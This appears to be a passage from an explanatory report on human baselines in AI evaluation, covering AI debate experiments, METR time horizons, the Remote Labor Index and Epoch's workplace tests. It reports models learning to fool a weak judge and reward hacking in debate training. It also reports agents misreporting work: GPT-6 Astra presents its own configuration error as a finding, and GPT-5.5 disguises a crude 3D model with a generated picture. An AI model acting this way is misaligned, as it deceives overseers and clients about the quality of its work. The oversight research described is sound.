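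Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not really change after a consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks because the judges started below the 50% they could expect from tossing a coin. Their final accuracy was also far below the 90% that Barnes and colleagues wanted.

| Debaters or advisers | Judges | Right after one adviser | Right after debate |
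|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | A model | 54% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Carro and colleagues) | People | 49% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Carro and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 79% |

The result in the last row is disappointing given that Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time before reading anything. Both the debates and the consultancies seem to have made it less accurate, although the drop after debates could be chance. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, but most of the other models changed little or got worse. A developer who wants a cheap model to do the judging therefore can't rely on experiments with human judges, because those experiments used people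 in place of AI debaters but didn't test replacing the human judge with a model.

### Which part of a debate helps?

The human experiment compared a single adviser with debate, which differs in two ways: the judge hears both sides, and each side can answer the other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues (2024) separated these differences by adding a version in which two advisers argue for opposite answers without responding to each other.

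| Arrangement | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two advisers who don't respond to each other | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Most of the advantage came from hearing both sides. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, likewise found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. The first experiment by Parrish and colleagues therefore probably didn't fail because it lacked rebuttals, especially as adding them didn't help. A likelier explanation is that their judges could look at the passage and the quotations themselves, so the arguments added little.

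Elasky and colleagues studied judges who could see all the information, using programming problems and visual puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a second model (the critic) agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the condition makes sense because a critic who knows no more than the judge has little to offer.

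### Do people lie and argue like models?

The main objection to human debaters is that they may argue, deceive and fail differently from models. In 2023, GPT-4 was much worse at lying than the debate team, but models may now be better at it than people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared people and models as persuaders and found the models more persuasive overall. Arguing for the truth also helped the models less than it helped people. If the same is true of debate, testing it with human liars would make it look safer than it is.

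That comparison warrants caution, partly because it concerned conversations with a persuader. In a debate, an opponent can expose a lie, and Khan and colleagues found that the advantage of arguing for the truth grew as debaters became more persuasive. The human persuaders may also have been unskilled. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues point out in *This House Debates AI* that many studies compare models with weak human baselines, and they instead set a model against 20 experienced debaters.

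Training is a bigger difference. A student debater may practise for months, but developers can put a model through a huge number of debates and reward it for winning, and it may learn tricks that no person would try. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model this way on mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model scores the answers during training.) The model learned to write solutions and to criticise them, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was right.

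In early trials without a word limit, the criticisms kept getting longer until the critic won on almost every problem, apparently because the judge favored length. After the team limited criticisms to 150 words, debate worked as its inventors had hoped, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling.

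The human experiments did not reveal this problem. They had length limits from the start, and a very long criticism might irritate a human judge more than impress them. Michael and colleagues did warn that their dishonest debaters might have missed a strategy that would defeat the method, and that perhaps only strongly trained AI debaters would find it. Good results with human debaters are therefore weak evidence that a method will still work once AI debaters are trained.

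### Does a failure with people carry over?

A common reply to the objection is that failures with people carry over to AI better than successes do. Barnes and colleagues argue that if a set of rules can't get helpful answers from human experts, getting them from models with superhuman expertise will probably be hard too. Irving and Askell also thought a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one, because they expected supervision to get harder as AI improved. On this view, if a method fails with skilled people who follow the rules in good faith, it has a fault that better models won't necessarily fix.

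The most convincing example comes from the physics debates. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe a trick they could not prevent, which they call an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater builds a long argument from many small claims that each sound like something an honest debater would say. At least one is false, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument.

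Suppose two arguments have 100 steps each, and one is sound while the other has a single false step. A judge with time to check five random steps in each has only a 5% chance of finding the false step, and will otherwise see no flaw in either argument.

More able debaters would not necessarily solve this, because while an honest debater could search a longer argument for the mistake, a dishonest one could also write a longer argument. Theorists have since tried to solve the problem by changing the rules of debate. Elasky and colleagues describe a newer form designed to reduce the risk, but they tested a different one. The good results with models don't show that the problem has gone away, because a short debate about a story, with verified quotations, leaves little room for a long chain of claims.

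The reading experiments of 2022 only partly support the reply. Michael and colleagues later got a good result with people by changing the set-up, so better models weren't needed. But anyone who had concluded from the earlier failure that debate in general doesn't work would have given up too soon, and Parrish and colleagues had warned against that conclusion.

Better models could fix other failures. In 46% of the debates that misled judges in the 2023 experiment, the honest debater had missed or misused important evidence. A model that searches the whole story thoroughly might avoid those mistakes. People are also poor stand-ins when the rules require copying a debater. If the version with two people on each side had failed, the version with real copies might still have worked. As with an expert who fails behind an interface, the failure counts against the idea only if the stand-in had everything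 important that the machine would have.

To investigate the cause, researchers can return to the debates that went wrong, give the honest debater more time and the opponent's full argument, and show the judge the revised reply. If the judge now picks the right answer, the problem was probably the debater's skill, and a better model may do well under the same rules. If the debater still can't find the flaw, or the judge still can't recognise it, they have good reason to change the rules before trying them on a model.

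## What do expert baselines say about agents working alone?

Agents can now finish some long jobs alone, but most of their work still falls short of what a client or an employer would accept from a person. By November 2026, leading models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about a week. As of July, the best model had matched the professional on only 15.8% of a set of freelance projects. In November, none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its own staff. These results rest on three different human baselines, which are the time a person needs, a person's finished work, and a standard the work has to meet, so an agent can do well by one measure and badly by another.

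### Timing people to measure models

METR's time horizon is the best-known use of an expert baseline. It measures a model's ability by how long people take to do the tasks the model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced it in 2025 with 170 tasks of widely varying length, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

| Example task | Human time |
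|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster on a graphics chip | 8 hours |

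METR began by timing skilled people with about five years of relevant experience on average. Their more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the shortest tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the two sets of longer tasks. Researchers estimated the time for 21 tasks that had no usable human attempt.

The next step was to give each task a single length, which is normally the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish a task in 30 and 120 minutes and a third gives up, the length is the square root of 30 × 120, or 60 minutes. The third person doesn't count. An ordinary average would give 75 minutes, but it lets one slow person pull the figure up a long way, and METR found that the geometric mean predicted models' success better. (Seven research tasks worked differently. People had a fixed eight hours for each, and a model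 had to match the average score of those who used the time.)

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fitted a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β describes how steeply success falls as t increases. The 50% time horizon is h, because the fraction is 1/2 when t equals h, whatever β is.

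Suppose a model has h = 120 minutes and β = 1. Its predicted success rate is 50% on a two-hour task, 80% on a 30-minute task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. This ratio is fairly typical, since the models in the 2025 study had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of 2 seconds, while o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over those six years, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

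### What a two-hour horizon doesn't mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects reading it as the time an agent can be left alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but an agent could also run all night on a job that a person finishes in ten minutes.

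Repeating a short task doesn't make it a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, a month's expense claims are a short task, however many there are. But an agent that gets 99% of claims right, with errors falling at random, has only a 37% chance of getting 100 claims all right. Leaving it alone with all 100 is therefore much riskier than leaving it alone with one, even though the time horizon is the same for both.

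Near an agent's 50% horizon, the chance of success also varies from task to task, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who could tell in advance which tasks belonged to the reliable third might reasonably leave the agent alone with those, but the horizon doesn't identify them.

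The human times come from people who were new to the work. On a handful of real problems from one of METR's own code repositories, its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a "two-hour task" would take someone who already knew the job between 7 and 24 minutes. An experienced employee who reads that a model has a two-hour horizon will probably think it can do much harder work than it can.

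METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. A program can mark the answers, no other people are involved, and a single mistake has serious consequences in very few tasks. METR scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they were improving at about the same rate on messier and tidier tasks.

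Someone who wants to stop checking an agent's work usually needs a success rate well above 50%. By the formula above, the invented model with a two-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 73 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result completely. Extrapolating to 99% is especially doubtful because real models occasionally fail at tasks that should be trivial.

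### How good are the human times?

This method depends on the human times, which are least reliable for the long tasks that matter most for the latest models. METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only 5 of the 31 had measured human times, and METR used estimates for the rest.

The estimates are rough. In a later research note, METR calculated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could easily take two. The longest tasks on a list are also especially likely to have overestimated lengths. METR's rough correction for this would lower the 50% horizons of the strongest models by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

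The human failures affect the estimates in the opposite direction. Half the attempts on longer tasks failed, and METR ignored them when it set the tasks' lengths. If most people fail a task and one quick expert finishes it in an hour, an hour understates how hard the task is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published under a pseudonym, accounted for failed attempts and got horizons 28% to 47% longer.

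METR left the failures out because its payment scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up early on a hard task, since they could expect to earn more by moving on to another. METR also calculated a time horizon for the people themselves. It was only 1.5 hours, though one might expect about eight because they could spend up to eight hours on a task. METR considers this figure artificially low. It probably reflects the pay more than people's ability, so nobody knows how reliable a well-motivated expert would have been on the same tasks.

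The time a task takes people may also be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI, even when that time is measured accurately. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily again. So a model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

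One possible reason is that short tasks involve a lot of reading. METR watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Two tasks may therefore take equally long even though one requires much more skill.

As models approached the end of METR's task list, the results became sensitive to small choices. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced it to about 7. When METR instead counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, which improved the model's record, the horizon fell to 9 hours. This happened because a few failures at easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

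By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, none of which was longer than 30 hours.

The growth trend is more trustworthy than the individual horizons. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts equally and the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to better people, which could also distort the growth rate. The choice of tasks affects the growth rate too, as METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 with the enlarged collection.

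Forecasters can therefore get some use from the trend even if the hours are off by a factor of two, but a manager deciding what an agent may do today needs the hours to be accurate.

### Where the two curves cross

People also fail more often as tasks get longer, which the 50% and 80% horizons don't account for. One proposed alternative is to plot success rate against task length for both the model and METR's human participants, and find where the two curves cross. The model is more reliable than the people on tasks shorter than that length and less reliable on longer ones. This seems closer to what an employer wants to know, since the alternative to an agent is a person who also makes mistakes.

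The curves become straight lines when the log-odds of success are plotted against log₂ t, where t is task length in minutes. The log-odds are about 2.55 − 0.39 log₂ t for METR's participants and 4.1 − 0.58 log₂ t for GPT-5. GPT-5's line starts higher and falls faster, and the two lines meet where log₂ t is about 8.1, or roughly four and a half hours. GPT-5 was therefore more reliable than METR's participants on tasks up to twice as long as its own 50% horizon.

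For Claude Opus 4.5, the same method produced an absurd crossing point of 444 billion minutes, or about 844,000 years. The model's success fell with task length at nearly the same rate as people's, so the two lines were nearly parallel and met very far out.

The human success rate depends on how hard people tried. By METR's fitted curve, its participants would succeed at about 22% of 16-hour tasks. They would outperform Claude Opus 4.5 only on tasks longer than 844,000 years, so the model does better at any realistic length. If better-motivated people would have succeeded at 50% of 16-hour tasks, they would outperform the model on any task longer than 36 minutes.

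The comparison is still a good idea, but METR's existing data can't support it. It would require paying experts to persist with long tasks and recording their failures as carefully as their successes. The 50% horizon is less sensitive to this problem because it uses only the times of people who succeeded.

### Week-long tasks and judgment

METR's latest report came out on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

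Most of the human times in the new collection are experts' estimates of how long an expert would take, because timing people on tasks this long requires so much work. Having four people attempt each of 100 week-long tasks would take about 16,000 hours, more than six times the total human work in the 2025 study.

METR also added tasks that require judgment and no program can mark. In one, models had to design an evaluation that METR could use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few of these tasks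 to estimate how fast such abilities are growing.

In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on the real tasks its employees gave them than on the tasks in METR's original collection. Faisal also describes a calculation by the author and investor Ramez Naam, based on data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam put the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher.

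Some of that difference may come from whose time is counted. METR's contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers who knew the code, so a horizon measured in employees' minutes would be several times shorter than one measured in contractors' minutes, even if the model performed equally well. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, which is a factor of 33 or more. The rest could come from messier instructions, stricter standards or employees passing on the jobs they found hard.

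### Would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, rates agents by the quality of their finished work instead of the length of the tasks they can do. It contains 240 real freelance projects from fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the client's instructions, the input files and the work that a paid professional delivered. An agent gets the same instructions and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the judges consider the agent's work at least as good. The index also records how long the professionals took, but the main score doesn't use those times.

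In one project, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a pointed oval stone instead of a rectangular one. The agent had to deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. Claude Fable 5 did this far better than earlier models, but it crudely rounded the small claws that hold the stone, and a jeweller's client would not have accepted the work.

When the index came out, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3%, and Claude Fable 5 15.8% (38 of the 240 projects).

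Better models probably account for much of this increase, but the test conditions also improved. The newer agents had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, because its higher prices would have used up $50 on most projects. The rates are therefore best read as what each model could achieve with generous support.

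Agents did about as well on projects that had taken the professional a long time as on quick ones, and perhaps slightly better, so the Center for AI Safety concluded that a time horizon would make no sense for this work. A professional can transcribe a piece of music or try out a video game fairly quickly, but current agents can't do either well. However, they can finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours.

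METR's tasks are more alike, so differences in length may reflect differences in difficulty. In a collection that includes rings, bathrooms and advertisements, the kind of work seems to matter much more than its length. A company can't use a time horizon measured on software to decide which of its other jobs are short enough to delegate.

The index also gives reason for caution about replacing human reviewers. Its developers built an automated judge, an agent that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. They adjusted it until it agreed overall with the human judges on four earlier models, then tried it on two new ones.

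| Models | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models together | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress. But it would be dangerous to use it to decide which work to accept. Even if it accepted all the GPT-5.5 work that the human judges accepted, about two thirds of what it accepted would be work they had rejected.

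In one architectural project, for example, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was a crude, misshapen block. To notice this, a reviewer has to open the 3D model in the right program and look around. Agents are still bad at operating such programs, so an AI reviewer tends to miss the same things as the AI worker.

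OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with GDPval, its test of economically useful work. The Center for AI Safety notes that GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, and that OpenAI does not regard it as a full replacement for them. GDPval aims to cover the economy broadly, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that choosing fields by their share of GDP is a mistake, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. Their own competing benchmark concentrates on fields such as chip design and biology. That suits tracking the most advanced models, but a manager with expense claims to process would learn more from a test that included office work.

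### Would an employer accept it?

Epoch AI tested models on its own work. The idea came from Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which researcher Anson Ho proposed testing AI from time to time on tasks that people do regularly in their jobs. Ho gave agents some of his own tasks, and they failed all of them.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, extended this to five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the models' work with a rubric listing what Epoch would expect if an employee had done it. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over. In October 2026, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

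Hong and colleagues regard 65% as a failure because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. The missing 35% may also be the hardest part. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who saw only the write-up might have believed it. This error alone would have made the conclusion wrong, even if the rest of the experiment had been done perfectly.

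Epoch originally included a task on making basic charts but dropped it because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. In this case, testing a model against an employer's standard led directly to a decision to delegate. Removing tasks that models have mastered also keeps the average score down, so a flat average across rounds of testing wouldn't necessarily mean that models had stopped improving.

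Fable 5.1 did worse at the designers' more demanding work. When Hong and colleagues gave it many examples of Epoch's style and asked for a graphic, it produced one cluttered with far too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task made a simple, clear chart. A model can evidently be ready to make a chart that someone else has specified without being ready to decide what the chart should show.

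In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. Anyone choosing between them by that index would have missed a large difference in how much correction their work needed.

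Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. So whether an agent is "as good as a person" can depend on whether that person is a contractor or an employee, much as METR's time horizons depend on whether the person already knows the code. A contractor is the right comparison if the company would otherwise hire one. An employee is a better comparison when the work goes straight into something the company publishes under its own name.

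In these tests too, the models judged their own work poorly, preferring it to better work by people. The Remote Labor Index had also found that agents were too optimistic about their work, and added the critic for that reason. An agent that decides for itself when a job is good enough will probably stop too early.

Epoch is one small research organisation, and its standard may not suit anyone else. The standard also describes what Epoch expects from employees, who may sometimes fall short of it. If a few employees did the tasks under the same conditions, and graders didn't know whose work they were reading, the results would show how often a competent person scores 100%.

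### Comparing the yardsticks

| Yardstick | What people provide | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | The time a task takes them | Usually, passing an automatic check |
| Remote Labor Index | A finished piece of work | Judges find the agent's work at least as good |
| Epoch's tests | The standard expected of an employee | Work that needs no correction |

The employer's standard is the most relevant to a decision about unsupervised work, because it comes closest to measuring whether someone would have had to step in. The time horizon is useful for tracking progress over several years, but it is the least relevant to this decision, because a model is by definition expected to fail half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon.

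In the invented expense claim from the comparison of bookkeeper and model, the employee took 5 minutes to explain a claim and 15 to review it. An error added 20 minutes if the review caught it and 100 if it didn't. If half the claims contain errors, the employee spends an average of 30 minutes per claim with review and 55 without. If a fifth do, review is still slightly faster, at 24 minutes against 25. This employee should therefore keep reviewing the claims at both of METR's usual success rates, 50% and 80%.

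One advantage of the Remote Labor Index over Epoch's average score is that it counts whole jobs. An agent that meets 65% of the requirements on every job would get the same average rubric score as one that meets all of them on 65% of jobs and none on the rest. The second agent might be safe to leave alone with the jobs it does well, while the first would need correcting every time. But requiring professional-quality work may be too strict for some purposes, since a client might accept something slightly worse for a tenth of the price.

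A manager could count how many whole jobs meet the standard the company already uses. For example, the finance department could have the agent and a bookkeeper separately prepare the same 200 real expense claims, then accept or return each one without knowing who prepared it. The result would be the share of claims that the agent and the bookkeeper each get accepted without correction.

That share would still not measure how bad the rejected claims were. If an agent stops and reports that it can't read a receipt, the employee loses a few minutes, but if it invents a plausible amount, as GPT-5.5 invented its bathroom, the company may face an audit. An automation rate counts each as one failure, so the finance department would also need to record what each error would have cost if nobody had caught it.

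## When does a human stand-in give the wrong answer?

A test with a human stand-in can mislead even when every number in it is accurate. The people may be the wrong ones to compare with, or they may have worked under harder conditions than the AI. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on questions about pictures. Thirteen beat people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, but only six beat people who read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Users' beliefs about the stand-in can also affect the result, because people may let a human expert do things they wouldn't let a machine do.

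### Which people?

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Participants would get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. For each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, the result would be the percentage of the sample that the AI outperforms. This suits the team's question, which is how close AI has come to people's general abilities.

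A baseline drawn from the general public doesn't suit a decision about one job, and Burnell and colleagues say that anyone deploying a system must also test it on the actual work. Suppose members of the public get 70% of a company's expense claims right, its employees 85%, its bookkeepers 95% and the agent 88%. If employees currently file their own claims and nobody checks them, the manager should compare the agent with the employees, and it does slightly better. If a bookkeeper currently prepares the claims, the manager should compare the agent with the bookkeeper, and it does clearly worse.

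Testing the chat window itself also calls for the bookkeeper, because an ordinary employee's mistakes might put staff off a good idea.

Specialists are also the usual choice for tests of dangerous knowledge. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They consider human experts the most informative comparison in most of these tests, since a model that falls well short of them is less worrying. Beating the general public at virology would be weak evidence of danger, because most people know almost no virology. They also want reports to state the experts' specialties, since a doctorate in biology may have little to do with the threat.

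Even people with relevant experience can give a misleading baseline if the test differs from the task they know. *DriveStreamBench* (2026) tests whether models watching a driving video can alert the user at the right moment. Its human baseline comes from 24 licensed drivers with at least five years' experience, but they watched clips and pressed a key at most once per session. They rarely raised false alarms about pedestrians and other vulnerable road users crossing, but had more trouble timing the real alerts. On an actual road they would have had mirrors, a steering wheel and the risk of a crash, so *DriveStreamBench* presents their scores only as a reference point for video clips.

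The drivers received about $20 each, however well they did. Unlike METR's bonuses, flat pay doesn't reward giving up early, but it gives people no financial reason to try hard.

### How long did they look?

Kang and colleagues had people answer 960 questions from ten benchmarks under four conditions. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would get half right.

| Time with the picture | When people saw the question | Correct answers |
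|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | Only after the picture | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before and after | 68.7% |
| As long as they liked | Only after the picture | 75.8% |
| As long as they liked | Before and after | 81.0% |

Seeing the question first added 5.2 points when people had time to search the picture, but only 1.8 when they didn't. On one benchmark, the best and worst conditions were 24 points apart. Whether a model is "better than people" at these questions can therefore depend on how the people were tested, which most readers may not think to ask about.

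Kang and colleagues recommend the last condition as the standard because it is closest to how models usually work, but people can do better than they did in that condition. On V*, a benchmark that asks about small details in large pictures, they got 60.6% of the questions right, whereas the benchmark's creators had reported 98.95% for people. The two figures come from different sets of questions and different answer formats, but the screen probably explains part of the difference, because participants couldn't zoom in and some of the details may have been too small to see. A model may therefore beat people under those conditions because it has better access to the picture, not because it has better judgment.

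### Half of the benchmarks give no human score

Readers usually can't check for such problems. Kang and colleagues also examined 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of this kind. Fifty-two gave no human result, and 28 of the other 49 didn't say how many people took part. Only one paper stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

The studies behind these papers may have been careful, as Kang and colleagues point out, and some of the human scores were only meant to show that the questions had answers. A few capable people are enough to show this, as with the three who steered the butter robot. But the same score becomes misleading when someone later quotes it as the human level.

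The problem goes well beyond pictures. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines used to evaluate AI models. They drew on research on measurement and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, carry out and report baselines, then checked each baseline against a list of these recommendations. They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably, even though developers often describe models as "super-human".

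McCaslin and colleagues base several of their warnings on this work. Small samples give noisy estimates, and recruiting experts through one network can bias the result. Researchers sometimes give people a shortened test to save money, which makes the scores harder to compare. A claim that a model is "above human average" means little if researchers don't say which humans they tested.

Under the STREAM standard, developers should report how many people were in the baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, their scores, the uncertainty in those scores, and any difference between their test and the model's. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. In an invented example report by McCaslin and colleagues, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. If a real model scored 68% against such a baseline, nobody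 could say whether it was better or worse than the average expert of that kind.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The report on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it had become worrying. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

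One of those added comparisons was uneven, as Reed and colleagues note. On a test about fixing problems in virology experiments, the experts had to find every correct answer to each question, while the model had to find only one. OpenAI's o3 and its older o1 both scored 59% when they had to find only one correct answer, but 44% and 35% respectively when they had to find them all. A reader who saw only the easier version's scores would have missed the progress between the two models and overrated both relative to the experts.

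STREAM covers how well developers report a test, not how good the test is. A developer could describe a poor baseline in full and still meet the standard, but readers could at least see its flaws.

### Borrowing people from an older study

Recruiting people costs money, so researchers may reuse human scores from an earlier experiment. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had agents do ten psychology experiments in a web browser, such as spotting fraudulent emails or judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. No human participants did these versions. Of the 31 human baselines for accuracy, 24 come from data that the original studies released.

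The agents also had an advantage because Fernandez and colleagues switched off the deadlines for individual answers, so that a slow model wouldn't appear to have missed a question. Agents took up to about ten times as long as people to respond, mostly because the model had to process a screenshot before each action.

The scoring formula shows how such a difference could flatter an agent. If the agent's result is x, and the people in the old study averaged μ with a standard deviation of σ, the agent's score is

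Φ((x − μ)/σ),

where Φ converts the distance from the average into a share of a normal, bell-shaped distribution. An agent that equals the average person scores 0.5.

Suppose people who had two seconds for each answer got 80% right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. An agent that gets 85% with no deadline scores Φ(0.5), or 0.69, and looks better than most people. If the same people would have averaged 90% without the deadline, with the same standard deviation, the agent should have scored Φ(−0.5), or 0.31, which is worse than most people. The agent's performance is the same in both comparisons, and only the deadline given to the people changes its score.

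Fernandez and colleagues didn't measure how large this effect was, and they make no claim about how agents compare with people on CogArena itself. In the sessions with enough usable data, their agents averaged only 0.345 for accuracy, so the borrowed baselines didn't make them look superhuman. Some differences also worked against the agents. For example, the software gave them single screenshots, so they couldn't see a cloud of dots move.

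The expense manager might also borrow a baseline, using the bookkeepers' error rate from last year. If the bookkeepers were rushing through 60 claims a day at the end of a quarter, that comparison would make an agent tested on ten claims with no time limit look better than it should. A bookkeeper could provide a fairer baseline by doing the same ten claims at a normal pace, which would take perhaps a morning.

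### Who do users think is helping them?

When users are part of the test, their beliefs about the performer can matter as much as what the performer does. Wiesenfeld and Nov asked people how much guidance they wanted with decisions about health and money. According to *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*, a blog post about their study, people wanted a human expert to give them the options and a recommendation, but preferred an AI to set out the options and leave the choice to them.

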